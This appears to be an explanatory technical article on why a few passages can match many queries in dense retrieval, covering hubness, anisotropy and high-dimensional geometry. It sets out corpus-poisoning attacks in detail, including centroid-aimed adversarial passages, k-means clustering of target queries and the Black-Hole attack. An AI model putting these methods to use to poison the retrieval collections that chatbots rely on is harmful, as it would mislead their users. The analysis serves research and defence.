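# Why a Few Passages Can Match Many Queries: Hubness and Anisotropy in Dense Retrieval

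## How dense retrieval ranks passages, and what needs explaining

Dense retrieval searches text by meaning. A neural network converts each passage in a collection into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of several hundred numbers, and does the same with each query. The retriever then returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Many search engines work this way, and so do chatbots that look up documents before they answer.

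Hubness is a strong imbalance in how often the items in such a collection appear as nearest neighbours. A few items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many points, while most are neighbours of few points or none. Hubs can arise by accident, but in 2023 researchers showed that they could also make them on purpose, as short passages that rank near the top for thousands of unrelated questions. Attempts to explain hubs draw on the geometry of embeddings, particularly anisotropy, which means that a set of embeddings is spread unevenly across directions.

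### From a query to a ranked list

Older search engines match words. Their standard scoring formula, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains, with rarer words counting more. This works poorly when the question and answer use different words. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* whose answer is in a passage that contains the phrase "the villain Sauron". A good encoder places the two phrases close together. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, their retriever DPR ranked a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

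DPR uses two networks, a query encoder and a passage encoder, each of which outputs a vector of 768 numbers. Other retrievers use a single network for both jobs. In either design, the system encodes the query and the passage separately and compares their vectors only at the last step. This makes it practical to search a large collection, because the operator can embed all the passages once, in advance (21 million for DPR), and embed only the query at search time.

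Most systems compare vectors using one of two formulas. The dot product multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. This sum equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine alone, so it ignores the lengths. For vectors of length 1, the two formulas give the same result.

In a toy case with two coordinates, the query is at (1, 0) and there are three passages: A at (0.8, 0.6), B at (0.6, 0.8) and C at (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, so dot product and cosine similarity give the same scores, 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. A system that returns the top two results (k = 2) shows A and B. If a passage D is added at (1, 2), its dot product with the query is 1, so it ranks first. Its cosine is only 0.45, because D points well away from the query and its high dot product comes from its length.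 Under cosine similarity, the top two are still A and B.

D had to score above 0.6, the score of the query's second-best passage. A query's entry threshold is its similarity to its current k-th result, which a new passage must exceed to enter the top k. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) start their analysis of attacks from this condition in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. Each query has its own threshold, which is high when the collection holds many close matches. Adding passages can raise the threshold but never lower it.

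### Contrastive training

The encoders get their geometry from contrastive training. Each training example sets a query and a matching passage against a number of passages that do not match, and training adjusts the network so as to pull the matched pair together and push the others apart. For a query q, a matching passage p⁺ and non-matching passages p₁⁻, p₂⁻ and so on, DPR's loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)) / ( exp(s(q, p⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(s(q, pⱼ⁻)) ) ]

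where s is the dot product. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right passage out of the line-up, and the loss falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Non-matching passages come cheaply. DPR's training handles 128 questions at a time and uses each question's passage as a non-match for the other 127. It also adds one decoy per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer.

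Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, trained the retriever Contriever with a loss of the same kind, but divided every score by a constant, the temperature, before exponentiating. A low temperature magnifies small differences between scores. If the matching passage scores 0.8 and a single rival scores 0.6, the fraction is 0.55 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.05. They needed no labelled questions, because they treated two random spans from the same document as a matched pair and spans from other documents as non-matches.

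This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every passage being compared would leave it unchanged. Training therefore determines which of the compared passages scores highest, but it doesn't directly limit the score of text that is never compared.

### Passages that rank highly for thousands of questions

Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the collection that a retriever searches. Unlike an attack on training data, it does not change the retriever. The threat is realistic for collections drawn from Wikipedia or Reddit, where anyone can contribute text.

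The puzzle comes from a finding by Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They worked mainly with Natural Questions and a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. With full access to a retriever's weights, they used the 132,803 training queries to compose passages of 50 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), seeking text whose embedding had the highest possible average similarity to those queries. They then added the passages to the collection and ran 3,452 test queries that they had not used in the optimisation. They measured success as the share of test queries with at least one planted passage in the top 20 results.

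On Contriever, a single planted passage entered the top 20 for 84.2% of the test queries, or about 2,900 questions on all sorts of subjects. The figure was 0.0% on DPR-nq, the version of DPR trained on Natural Questions, and 1.0% on ANCE, which was also trained on labelled data. Planting fifty passages, fewer than two for every 100,000 genuine ones, raised the figures to 99.4%, 18.8% and 34.3%, respectively.

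Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code. The table compares the two groups' top-20 success rates on Natural Questions, in percent. DPR-mul is DPR trained on several question sets, and Contriever-ms is Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries with matching passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
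|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 48.4 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

The main pattern holds up except for Contriever-ms, where one passage reached 48.4% of queries in the rerun and 0.5% in the original. The second group suspected a typo in the original but had no reply from its authors by the time they published. The difference matters for any explanation, because further training on real queries nearly eliminates the single-passage attack on Contriever if 0.5% is right, but removes less than half of the effect if 48.4% is right. The rerun figure is safer because it averages five runs that agreed closely. The DPR-nq figure for 50 passages is also uncertain, since the rerun result was well under half the original and came from a single run because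 of the computing required.

Zhong and colleagues also added the 50 passages they had made for Contriever to collections on other subjects. The passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and 76.1% of queries in a scientific citation task. To test whether this was because the new queries resembled some of the training queries, the researchers planted only one passage for each test query, the one they had made for the most similar group of training queries. Success stayed at 94.2% on Natural Questions but dropped to 28.6% on the citation task, where many of the hits had come from passages made for other groups of queries.

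The passages hardly work on any retriever except the one they were made for. Passages made for Contriever succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries even on its close relative Contriever-ms, and passages did not transfer between model families. This suggests that their success depends on how a particular network arranges its embeddings rather than on their wording.

The same researchers also composed passages to maximise scores for groups of queries under BM25, which ranks passages by matching words. They got texts such as the word "what" repeated fifty times, and 50 such passages had a success rate of 0%. The passages made for Contriever also had a 0% success rate under BM25. A likely reason is that BM25 gives least weight to the words that many questions share, and a 50-token passage has no room for the rarer words of thousands of questions. In dense retrieval, by contrast, a passage's vector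 can lie fairly close to those of many queries without the passage sharing any particular word with them.

These are 2023 results on older models. Contriever is an outlier even among those, in large part because its dot-product score tends to be higher for longer vectors. The same attack does much worse on some newer retrievers (5.2% with 50 passages on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026)). An account of the geometry still has to explain why one passage can match most questions on one retriever in the table, and why the same attack fails on another.

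### Why the attack aims at the centroid

An attacker wants to get past the entry thresholds of as many queries as possible. The number of queries is hard to optimise directly because it jumps whenever a passage crosses a threshold and stays flat in between, and because the thresholds depend on a collection that the attacker may not be able to read. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore maximise the average similarity to a sample of queries instead, as the 2023 attack also did.

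The average has a convenient property. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the query embeddings, scaled to length 1, and let m be their centroid, that is, their average. For a passage embedding p, also of length 1, the average cosine with the queries is

(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ·p = m·p

because the average of several dot products with p equals the dot product of the average with p. The right-hand side is the length of m times the cosine of the angle between m and p. It is largest when p points in exactly the same direction as m. So the passage with the highest average similarity to a set of queries is the one whose embedding lines up with their centroid, and the individual queries drop out of the problem.

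The reproduction study used this to cut the time to make one passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes, by replacing each batch of queries with its mean embedding. With 50 passages, the shortcut did not lower the success rate, which was 99.4% on Contriever and 43.4% on ANCE. With a single passage, the results varied widely between runs (73.1% on Contriever, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points), which the researchers attributed to the random text from which each run starts.

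How similar can the best passage be? When p lines up with m, the average cosine equals the length of m. The square of that length is

m·m = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ

which is the mean cosine over all pairs of queries, including each query paired with itself. Call this mean c. Then

average cosine to the centroid's direction = √c

This is easy to check in three dimensions. Three queries at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal to each other. Of the nine ordered pairs, the three that pair a query with itself have cosine 1 and the other six have cosine 0, so c = 1/3 and √c ≈ 0.577. The centroid's direction is (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), and its cosine with each query is also 0.577.

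With many queries, the self-pairs barely affect c, which depends almost entirely on how similar different queries are to one another. For 1,000 mutually perpendicular queries, c is 1/1,000 and the best average cosine is 0.03, which is useless to an attacker. If different queries instead have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, c is about 0.25 and the best average cosine is about 0.5. This helps the attacker because the best average cosine is the square root of c, so a central passage is twice as similar to the typical query as two typical queries are to each other.

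A high average does not guarantee a passage a place in the top k. If each of the three perpendicular queries has an entry threshold of 0.5, the central passage, with a cosine of 0.577 to each query, enters all three lists. If the thresholds are 0.7, it enters none, while a passage pointing in the same direction as one query enters that query's list despite a much lower average cosine of 0.33. Fully maximising the average guarantees a place in the top k only where the centroid's direction clears the thresholds, so Ben-Tov and Sharif's claim that it guarantees one is too strong as a general statement. However, they report a strong positive correlation between the average and the success rate over the course of their optimisation runs, for single passages aimed at the queries on one subject, so the average works well as a practical proxy.

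With the dot product, the centroid's direction is still the best one for a passage vector, but the score also grows in proportion to the vector's length, so it can exceed √c.

### One passage for each cluster of queries

An attacker who can plant several passages can aim each one at a different group of queries. Zhong and colleagues grouped the training queries using k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each vector in the group whose centroid is nearest. They then made one passage for each group with the same objective as before. One group in their examples consisted of questions about basketball, and its passage, though unreadable, contained the words "rookie" and "bulls".

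The square-root identity implies that a passage can have a higher average cosine with a cluster of similar queries than with a more varied set. Imagine a large set of queries, half on one topic and half on another. Queries on the same topic have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and queries on different topics have a cosine of 0. The average cosine between queries, c, is then about 0.25 over the whole set, so a single central passage averages 0.5 with them. Within one topic c is about 0.5, so a passage aimed at that topic averages 0.71 with its queries. If the entry thresholds are around 0.6, the central passage falls short, but two passages, one aimed at each topic, could cover nearly every query. The rise on DPR-nq from 0.0% with one passage to 18.8% with fifty looks like an example of this effect.

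The target for each passage is known in text analysis as a concept vector. Dhillon and Modha, in *Concept Decompositions for Large Sparse Text Data using Clustering*, define a concept vector as the centroid of a cluster of documents, scaled to length 1.

Clustering is only an approximation. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the set of passages that covers the most queries is at least as hard as the set cover problem, which has no known efficient exact method. They compared k-means with several other ways of dividing up the queries and found it generally the best. On some retrievers, a greedy method that repeatedly picks the point that clears the most remaining thresholds did slightly better when there were few passages to place. The success of k-means fits the identity, because on vectors of length 1 it looks for groups with a high mean pairwise cosine, which determines how close a central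 passage can come to its queries.

### Four explanations

The algebra shows where a passage's embedding should lie to match many queries. It does not explain why a real retriever's query embeddings are close enough together for one direction to match most of them, or why genuine passages do not already occupy the best positions and make the thresholds too high to exceed. It also does not show whether any 50-token text has an embedding in such a position. Researchers have proposed four explanations that bear on these questions.

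- High dimension may be the cause: in a space with hundreds of dimensions, points near the centre of a data set become nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other points, which is the basis of the attack that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, describe.
- Training may leave the embeddings bunched on one side of zero, so that even unrelated queries have a fairly high cosine with one another and a single direction lies close to them all.
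- The weakness may belong to particular retrievers, namely those whose score rewards long vectors or whose training did not cover the kinds of query and text that the attack uses.
- Queries and stored passages may occupy different regions of the space, so that a passage planted among the queries is closer to them than the genuine passages are.

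## The case that high dimension is the cause

The simplest explanation for hubs is high-dimensional geometry, which can produce them even when the data are random numbers. If geometry is the only cause, any retriever with embeddings of several hundred coordinates is vulnerable to hubs, however well its developers trained it.

### Measuring hubness

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, set out the standard version of this argument. They start with the k-occurrence of a point x, written Nₖ(x), which is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is k in any data set, and only the spread around the average can differ. Some later work draws a line. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2020), for example, defines a hub as a point whose k-occurrence exceeds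 the average by more than two standard deviations. Radovanović and colleagues instead describe the whole distribution by its skewness,

skewness = E[(Nₖ − μ)³] / σ³

where E stands for the average over all points, μ is the mean k-occurrence and σ is its standard deviation. Cubing gives extra weight to large deviations and keeps their sign, so a few very high counts make the skewness strongly positive.

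For example, with ten points and k = 1, the counts must add up to 10. If three points have a count of 0, four have 1 and three have 2, the distribution is symmetric and its skewness is 0. If one point has 6, four have 1 and five have 0, the skewness is 2.3.

The maximum skewness for a collection of n items is about √n, which is 100 for 10,000 items and 316 for 100,000. Skewness approaches this maximum when one item is on every list and the remaining places are spread thinly across the others. Because the maximum depends on collection size, skewness values from collections of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

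### Hubs in random data

Radovanović and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 random points and counted how often each point was among another's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. They drew every coordinate from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in one series, so that the points filled a cube, and from a normal (Gaussian) distribution in the other. The table gives the skewness of the counts and the rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean of the data.

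| Dimensions | Skewness, cube | Skewness, Gaussian | Correlation, cube | Correlation, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 19.2 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, the counts look random, and a point's position has almost no effect on them. By 20 dimensions, the hubs are mostly the points closest to the mean.

In any number of dimensions, points closer to the mean have a smaller average squared distance to the data. For a data set with centroid c, that average for a point x equals ‖x − c‖² plus a constant. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016), in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*, tested whether this advantage produces the hubs. They took 1,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, where the skewness was 2.83 for k = 10. They then took the squared distance between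 each pair of points and subtracted both points' squared distances from the centroid. The skewness fell to 0.38.

In high dimension, this average advantage puts central points on more lists of nearest neighbours. In the three-dimensional Gaussian set, a typical point is about 2.2 from the average other point but only about 0.1 from its nearest neighbour. Its nearest neighbours are the points immediately around it, whether or not they are near the middle of the data. In 100 dimensions, the average distance is about 14 and the nearest neighbour is still about 11 away. When all distances are so similar, a small average advantage can decide the ranking.

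This narrowing is called distance concentration. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates it with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions. Most of the distances are around 25, and none are below 20.

The advantage of being near the mean also grows with dimension. Radovanović and colleagues compared a Gaussian point at the expected distance from the mean with one two standard deviations closer. They proved that, above some dimension, the gap between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data keeps increasing as dimensions are added. The gap is about 0.6 in three dimensions and 0.96 in 100, while the spread of distances from a typical point stays at roughly 0.85.

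### A Gaussian example with 100,000 points

By the same reasoning, a vector planted exactly at the centre of a high-dimensional collection is typically closer to a stored point than another stored point is. Suppose 100,000 stored points have independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. In d dimensions, a point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so the typical distance is √d. The difference between two random points has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the typical distance between them is √(2d). *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) explains this larger distance by Pythagoras: two random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is close to the sum of their squared lengths.

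The centre is therefore closer to a query than a random point is by a factor of √2, in any dimension. To be the query's nearest neighbour, however, it has to be closer than all 100,000 stored points.

| Distance from a typical point to | 10 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| the centre | 3.2 | 27.7 |
| a random stored point | 4.5 | 39.2 |
| its nearest stored neighbour | 1.2 | 35.4 |

In 768 dimensions, the squared distances from a typical point average 1,536, with a standard deviation of only 68. The nearest of 100,000 points has a squared distance of about 1,255, a little over four standard deviations below the average, so it is about 35.4 away. The centre is much closer. In 10 dimensions, the stored points fill the space densely enough for a typical point to have a neighbour about 1.2 away, and the centre is much farther away than that. With 100,000 points, the nearest neighbour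 and the centre are equally distant from a typical point at around 75 dimensions.

### The empty centre

Stored points rarely occupy the centre, even though it is a good position, because a high-dimensional ball has almost no volume near its centre. A ball of half the radius has one eighth of the volume in three dimensions and 1/2⁷⁶⁸ of it in 768. So although the density of points in a Gaussian is highest at the centre, nearly all of them lie in a thin shell around it. Their distance from the centre averages about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

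Even the most central of the 100,000 points is about 25 from the centre. It is about 37 from a typical point, farther than that point's nearest neighbour, which is 35.4 away. It is a hub because it appears on a few per cent of all top-10 lists, while the average point appears on 0.01%. A vector placed at the centre would appear on practically every list.

Li and colleagues, whose Black-Hole attack plants vectors in this gap, looked for it in real embeddings. They used Contriever to embed passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and measured how far the passages lie from their centroid. Almost no passages lay within a considerable distance of the centroid. The same was true around the centroids of individual clusters, and under both Euclidean and cosine distance.

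Salvy and colleagues point out that removing the existing hubs would change little, because the next most central points would become hubs. In this setting, hubs are a property of the distribution rather than of a few odd items.

### The Black-Hole theorem for equal variance

Li and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian data satisfying a certain condition, a stored point xᵢ is closer to the centroid c than to any other stored point with probability at least 1 − δ. The general version allows uneven variance, which makes the condition harder to meet. Cosine similarity needs a separate argument. With variance 1 in every direction, the proof has three steps.

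1. Bound the distance to the centroid from above. Each coordinate of xᵢ − c has variance 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of stored points. A standard inequality for sums of squared Gaussian variables implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

   ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ (1 − 1/n)(d + 2√(d·t₁) + 2t₁), where t₁ = ln(2/δ).

2. Bound the distances to the other stored points from below. Each coordinate of xᵢ − xⱼ has variance 2. The proof applies the matching inequality to each of the n − 1 other points and adds up the chances of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every one of them satisfies

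   ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≥ 2(d − 2√(d·t₂)), where t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ).

3. Compare the bounds. If the lower bound in step 2 is greater than the upper bound in step 1, the centroid is closer than every other stored point, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 768 dimensions, 100,000 points and δ = 0.05, t₁ is 3.7 and t₂ is 15.2. The squared distance to the centroid is then at most 882 (a distance of 29.7), and the squared distance to any other point is at least 1,104 (a distance of 33.2), so the condition holds easily. The theorem is conservative, since it needs about 393 dimensions for a collection of this size, while the centre already has the advantage from about 75. In 10 dimensions the lower bound is negative, so the theorem is uninformative.

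The condition depends on the number of stored points only through its logarithm. With 768 dimensions of equal variance, it would still hold for about 30 trillion points, so an operator could not realistically fill the empty centre by adding passages.

Simulations by Li and colleagues agree with the theory. They drew collections from a single Gaussian and measured the share of points that were closer to the centroid than to any stored point. The share was close to 0 in 10 dimensions, over half in 100, and 1.0 in 1,000. The share fell as the collection grew. To imitate topics, they also drew collections from many separate Gaussians with 100 points each. The share then settled at around 0.6 to 0.7 and no longer depended on the size of the collection.

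Real embeddings fit the theory less well. The same researchers embedded HotpotQA passages with three versions of the BGE model, with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions, and varied the collection from 100 to 100,000 passages. In small collections, the overall centroid was usually closer to a passage than any other passage was, but in large ones it often wasn't. If 768-dimensional embeddings had equal variance in every direction, the centroid would still be the closest for at least 95% of passages, on average, in a collection of 100,000. The decline means that real passages are not distributed like a single round Gaussian cloud. They form clusters and vary much more in some directions than in others.

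Centroids of small clusters did much better. With one centroid for about every 100 passages, the share stayed above 0.84 under Euclidean distance and 0.74 under cosine distance at every collection size. This is partly because each centroid competes with fewer points, and the theorem requires only about 245 dimensions for 100 points, down from 393. New queries behaved much like stored passages. An attacker who plants one such vector for about every 100 passages can reach more than 90% of HotpotQA queries, but this is a much weaker result than one passage matching nearly every query.

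### How many dimensions real data have

The number of coordinates overstates the dimension of most real data because the coordinates depend on one another. Intrinsic dimension is, roughly, the smallest number of features needed to account for all the distances between the points. Radovanović and colleagues estimated it for 50 real data sets, including medical records, gene measurements, handwritten digits and text. Across these sets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension.

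They also changed the intrinsic dimension directly by shuffling the values within every column of each data set, so that each feature kept its own distribution but lost its connection with the others. One set of handwritten digits has 216 features but an intrinsic dimension of about 8.5. Shuffling raised its skewness from 0.8 to 5.5, and skewness also rose in most of the other high-dimensional sets. This is better evidence than the correlations, because it compares each data set with an altered copy of itself.

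Shuffling had much less effect on the six text collections, in which each document was a long list of word weights. It lowered the skewness of two collections and raised that of the other four by about half at most. A collection of 2,000 film reviews had the highest skewness of all 50 sets, 8.8, even though its estimated intrinsic dimension was 55, well below that of several less skewed text sets. Something besides dimension clearly affects skewness in text.

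In real data, hubs tend to be near the centre of a cluster rather than near the mean of the whole set. For a set of spoken letters, k-occurrence had a correlation of −0.31 with distance from the overall mean and −0.76 with distance from the nearest cluster centre. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the number of clusters that made the correlation strongest. Still, the pattern appears in most of the data sets, and it fits Li and colleagues' results with one centroid for each cluster.

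An operator probably can't get rid of hubs by shortening the embeddings without losing useful information. Radovanović and colleagues compressed several data sets with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. Skewness barely changed until only a small percentage of the features remained, and then it dropped suddenly. By that stage, the compression was starting to discard information about which points are similar.

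### Natural hubs in text retrieval

In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) measured hubs in modern dense retrieval using 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries from MS MARCO. They counted how many top-10 lists each passage appeared on. With CLS pooling, which takes a passage's embedding from one special token, the counts had a skewness of 141.4, and 97.45% of the passages appeared on no list.

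Some of the 100,000 passages must appear on no list, since 6,980 lists of ten have only 69,800 places. If the retriever had filled those places at random, about half of the passages would have been on no list. The skewness is far more unusual. It is nearly half of the maximum possible for 100,000 items, the value that would result if five passages appeared on almost every list and the rest shared the remaining places.

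That is an extreme case, and possibly a sign of a poor model. CLS pooling scored 49.3 on MTEB, a general test of embedding quality, while the best pooling method in the same paper's comparison scored 56.4. More usefully for the argument about dimension, one pooling method gave about a quarter of the skewness of a conventional model that averages its token vectors, even though both models have 768 dimensions. Their intrinsic dimensions may differ, but the number of dimensions in the embedding clearly doesn't determine how strong the hubs are.

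Hubs can also be quite mild. *MINER* (2026) reports counts from an image search test with 8,231 queries and 3,248 images. The most retrieved image was on 212 top-10 lists, while an equal split would have put each image on about 25. The skewness of the counts was 2.35, and only 1.6% of images were on no list. The top image reached 2.6% of queries, far below the 84.2% that Zhong and colleagues reached on Contriever with one planted passage, counting top-20 results.

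### The density objection

According to Salvy and colleagues, Low and colleagues argued in *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?* (2013) that the real cause of hubs is density gradients, not high dimension. A density gradient is a place where the data get denser in some direction. On this account, a point there is likely to find its nearest neighbour in the denser direction, where there are more points to choose from, so points in dense regions are nearest neighbours more often. In a Gaussian, density rises towards the centre from every direction.

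Data with uniform density can also have hubs if the data have a boundary. A point near a face of a cube can only have neighbours on the inner side, and in high dimensions nearly every point is near a face. In a cube with sides of length 1, 27% of the volume is within 0.05 of a face in three dimensions, and 99.997% is in 100 dimensions. On this view, the cube data in the 2010 experiments had hubs because the cube has a boundary.

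Radovanović and colleagues had already addressed part of this by considering points scattered evenly through all of space, with one cube marked out. They proved that when the dimension is high, the nearest neighbour of a point in the cube almost certainly lies outside it. If the data stop at the faces of the cube, the nearest neighbours must instead come from inside, and points closer to the centre are more likely to fill that role. They treat edges and centrality as two descriptions of the same thing.

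Hara and colleagues, with Radovanović as a co-author, gave the most convincing reply. They accept that hubs need a density gradient but show that a gradient alone is not enough. A one-dimensional Gaussian has a gradient, but no point on a line can be the nearest neighbour of more than two others. The limit is 5 in a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space, then grows exponentially with dimension. The points favoured by the gradient can therefore collect only as many neighbours as the dimension allows. Dimension still matters, even though Low and colleagues were right that it is not sufficient.

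A 1985 theorem by Newman and Rinott, restated by Radovanović and colleagues, specifies when hubs form in high dimensions for data with independent, identically distributed coordinates. Let X, Y and Z be three random values of one coordinate. The condition depends on β, the correlation between the distance from X to Y and the distance from X to Z. In a Gaussian, values near the middle are close to most others, so β is positive (1/4 for squared differences). On a torus, a space whose opposite edges join up, no position is special and β is 0.

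When the dimension goes to infinity first and the number of points second, the result depends on β. If β is positive, almost every point ends up as no other point's nearest neighbour, a vanishingly small share of the points takes nearly all the places, and the variance of the counts grows without limit. If β is 0, the counts follow the distribution that chance alone would produce. If the number of points goes to infinity first, no hubs form in either case. The dimension therefore has to be high relative to the amount of data, and the logarithm in the Black-Hole theorem gives an idea of how much data it would take to prevent hubs.

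*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) ignores these conditions. It finds that hubness increases with dimension and concludes that the effect "arises generically as a consequence of high-dimensional geometry", whatever the distribution. The torus is a counterexample to that claim. However, *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* notes that data without boundaries seldom arise in practice, and it would be hard to find a collection of documents with perfectly even density.

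### Spheres and cosine similarity

A uniform distribution on the surface of a sphere is a counterexample closer to dense retrieval, because many retrievers scale every embedding to length 1. Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hubs and Hyperspheres* that this distribution has a mean of zero and no density gradient along the surface. Rotating the sphere can move any point to any other position without changing the distribution, so every point has the same expected k-occurrence. Salvy and colleagues confirmed this with 20,000 points in 32 dimensions, finding clear hubs near the centre of a Gaussian sample but none in a uniform sample on a sphere.

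Scaling real embeddings to length 1 does not spread them evenly over the sphere, because it removes differences in length but leaves the directions as uneven as before. Salvy and colleagues still found hubs after projecting real data onto a sphere. Trosten and colleagues point out that spreading the points evenly, with no other constraint, would destroy the grouping of similar items that makes embeddings useful. Their method compromises between evenness and keeping similar items together.

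A collection with no natural hubs can also be open to attack. Suppose a database holds 100,000 vectors spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 768 dimensions and ranks them by Euclidean distance. A typical vector is about 1.3 from its nearest neighbour but exactly 1 from the centre. If the database accepts vectors of any length, an attacker could plant one at the centre, and it would be the nearest neighbour of practically every vector on the surface.

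Cosine similarity closes that gap because it ignores length, and the centre of the sphere, which was closest to nearly every point under Euclidean distance, has no direction. It also undermines the broader argument that high dimension causes hubs. In the 2010 experiments, Gaussian data compared by cosine had no hubs even in 100 dimensions, and Radovanović and colleagues explain that no vector in this setting is more central than any other. With 100,000 Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, a typical point has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, while even the best central direction has an average cosine of only about 0.003 with the points.

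The cube did produce hubs under cosine. Its coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, so the cosine between two random points averages about 0.75. Centring the cube at zero would leave every Euclidean distance unchanged but lower the average cosine to about 0. For a retriever that ranks by cosine, high dimension therefore produces a central vector only if the embeddings already favour some directions over others.

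## The case that off-centre embeddings from training are the cause

Training can make embeddings favour one direction, and under cosine similarity a vector can be central only if they do. On this view, one passage can match many unrelated questions because the average embedding is far from zero (mean offset).

Anisotropy takes two forms: mean offset and uneven variance, in which the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Either can occur without the other. For example, embeddings centred on zero can still vary mostly in ten directions. Only the offset matters to an attacker who wants a high average cosine over all queries, because if the queries' centroid is at zero, every passage has an average cosine of zero, however unevenly the queries vary.

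### Unrelated texts with and without an offset

As a baseline, if embeddings pointed in uniformly random directions, the cosine between a fixed vector and an embedding would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. For 768 dimensions, that is 0.036. A cosine of 0.3 would then be more than eight standard deviations above the mean, and only about 1 in 10¹⁷ random directions would reach it. At a billion such queries a day, one would come that close to a given planted vector roughly once every 300,000 years.

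Some real retrievers are close to this baseline, but others are far from it. As a control for their attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif measured the cosine similarity between toxic statements, with no optimised text added, and 50 unrelated MS MARCO queries. The mean was 0.001 for a retriever they label aMPNet and 0.685 for E5, a widely used family of retrievers from Microsoft.

Despite the near-zero figure, aMPNet's embeddings are not uniform. Their cosines had a standard deviation of 0.064, almost twice the baseline and about what random directions would give in 240 dimensions. This suggests that the embeddings have almost no mean offset but uneven variance.

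### The narrow cone in earlier language models

The offset was reported before most dense retrievers existed. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He et al., 2019) found that a translation model's learned word vectors lay in a narrow cone, so almost any two words had a positive cosine, whether or not they were related.

They traced the cone to how such models choose the next word. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and takes its dot product with the vector of each word in the vocabulary. Training moves the correct word's vector towards the hidden state and all the others away from it. Most words are rare, so a typical word is seldom the correct answer, and nearly every update pushes it away from some hidden state. If the hidden states lie to one side of zero, these pushes mostly point the same way, and the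 rare words end up together on the other side.

Gao and colleagues proved a version of this for the extreme case of a word that never appears in the training text. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling however far the word's vector moves in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region that contains them all) does not include zero. They also argued that layer normalisation, a standard component of these networks, makes this condition likely in practice. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports the emphasis on rare words with an experiment, reporting that freezing the vectors of rare tokens during training mitigates the whole problem.

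In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found the same shape inside three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. These models compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the sentence around it. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Every layer of the three models had a clear offset except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. Ethayarajh suggested that the cone is at least a by-product of taking context into account.

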